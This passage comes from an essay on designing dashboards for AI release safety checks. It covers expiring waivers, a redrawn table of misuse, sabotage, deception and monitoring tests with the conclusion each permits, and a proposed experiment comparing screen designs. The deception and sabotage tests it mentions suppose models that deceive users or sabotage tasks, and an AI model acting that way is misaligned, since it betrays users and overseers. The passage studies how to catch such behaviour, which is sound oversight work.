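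A waiver should end on a fixed date or when the model changes, whichever comes first. Two weeks seems reasonable for a test that takes a day to repair and run, though no experiment supports that number. The end date also has to have consequences, such as the gate withdrawing access to the model. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once the developer publishes them, so a waiver for that kind of release would in effect be permanent.

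The record should name the missing evidence, the reason, the claim the developer can no longer make, any temporary safeguards, the approvers and the end date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers also write a statement of their own understanding, including what they do not grasp and whether it matters. For row C, the statement might read: "I do not know whether this version deceives users. This matters because it will be able to send email for them. Until the test runs, it may only write drafts."

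Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to adopt an AI coding agent. They also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case, but have not yet tried them on anyone. Part of their motive is that AI-generated documents can look coherent without any human understanding behind them. A waiver that a model writes and a manager signs would have the same fault.

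The dashboard should also count how many times each check is waived. If a team waives the deception test for five releases in a row, the team should either repair the test or admit that it no longer requires this check.

### The example screen, redrawn

The table shows the six rows again, with the evidence that the first screen left out. The dates, version numbers and details of row A's prompts are invented. The headline would now read, "1 passed, 0 failed, 5 unresolved. Release blocked by rows B, C and F." This assumes that the developer's policy requires rows A, B, C and F.

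| Check | Status | Evidence | Coverage | Date and version | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Misuse test | Passed | 0 failures in 2,000 runs; up to 0.15% | 2,000 different prompts; similarity to real attacks not measured | 2 March, version 5 | The grader would probably flag fewer than 0.15% of answers to prompts like these |
| B. Sabotage test | Too few runs | 0 failures in 20 runs; up to 13.9% | 20 tasks | 2 March, version 5 | Sabotage is probably not common on such tasks; it could still be rare |
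| C. Deception test | Not run | Sandbox did not start | None | Attempted 3 March, version 5 | None |
| D. Deployment monitor | Partly monitored | 0 alerts; sensitivity not measured | 12% of traffic | 1–7 March, version 5 | The monitor flagged nothing in the traffic it examined |
| E. Mathematical guarantee | Cannot fail | Failure probability is at most 1 | None | 2 March, version 5 | None |
| F. Further safety test | Different version | Passed; number of runs not recorded | Version 4 only | 10 February, version 4 | Version 4 passed; nobody has shown that this applies to version 5 |

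The last column is the most useful and the easiest to abuse. If the release team writes it after seeing the results, "probably not common" can soon become "safe". The people who design a test should write the possible conclusions before it runs, including what to conclude if it never starts. Row E should be removed from the list of checks, through a recorded change to the policy, because no model could fail it.

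Six columns for each of 600 checks would be too much to read. NUREG-0700 recommends a top-level display that shows overall status, with the detail on lower levels. The dashboard's top level could show the name, status and permitted conclusion of each unresolved required check, with everything else one click away. This hides some evidence again, but the reviewer can see which records to open.

### What the choices rest on

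Very few of these choices rest on an experiment with anything like a safety dashboard.

| Choice | Experiments | Engineering standards | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tick without a valid pass | Silent aids and "Cancer Absent" messages, in other fields | Nuclear and aviation guidance on invalid data | – |
| "Not run" kept separate from "Failed" | Students confused sensor and process faults | Nuclear guidance | The wording |
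| A reason for each gap | One found riskier choices with an explanation | FHIR | Adding the consequence |
| The row stays when the verdict goes | – | Cockpit fields marked with an X | Applying this to lists |
| Counts and limits beside the verdict | Chart-reading studies, with mixed results | Nuclear guidance allows numerical estimates | The threshold |
| One unknown required check blocks release | – | "Test passed" lights | Which checks to require |
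| Waivers that stay visible and expire | – | Bypass indicators in nuclear plants | Who approves, and for how long |

The standards deserve some weight because they draw on decades of accidents and near misses, but they are not independent proof. The NRC's guidelines on failed instruments are based on earlier standards, plant experience and research, and its review found few studies of how such failures affect people. The FAA's circular is also guidance, and manufacturers can comply with the regulations in other ways.

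### Testing the new screen

A developer could test the two screens against each other. Each participant would read a short release policy that requires a deception test on the current version, then see either the old screen or the new one and decide whether to release the model. Both screens would draw on the same records, which participants could open. The right decision is to wait, so every release would count as an error.

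If 40% of people wrongly release the model with the old screen and 20% do with the new one, the experiment would need about 82 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Both rates are guesses, and the required sample size depends heavily on them. If the new screen reduced wrong releases only to 30%, the experiment would need about 356 people per group. Asking 20 people to make many decisions each would not fully substitute for recruiting more people, for the same reason that repeating one prompt does not fully substitute for testing more prompts.

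The new screen could also succeed by making everyone too cautious. To detect this, participants should also judge a model whose required checks all ran properly and passed, so any delay would be needless. If needless delays rose from 10% to 20%, the experiment would need about 199 people per group to have the same power. With 82 per group, it would have only about a 43% chance of detecting that increase, so a small experiment could easily show the screen's benefit without revealing the increase in needless delays.

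The main comparison should leave out the line "Release blocked", because participants might simply obey it. A third group could see the old screen with only row C's tick changed to "Not run". If that group did as well as the group that saw the full redesign, the extra columns would be hard to justify. A fourth group could see row C marked "Failed", to test whether people stop the release but misunderstand why.

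Researchers should log which records people open, how long they take, and whether they correctly answer a question such as "Has anyone tested this version for deception?" The participants should be people who review releases, and some should be colour-blind.

Finding out whether reviewers learn to ignore "Not run" would take several months of use, not a single session. The developer would need to plant an important missing test among hundreds of ordinary results, and could then compare how often reviewers caught it in the first week and in the last. It could also count how many unknowns they waived or relabelled in between.
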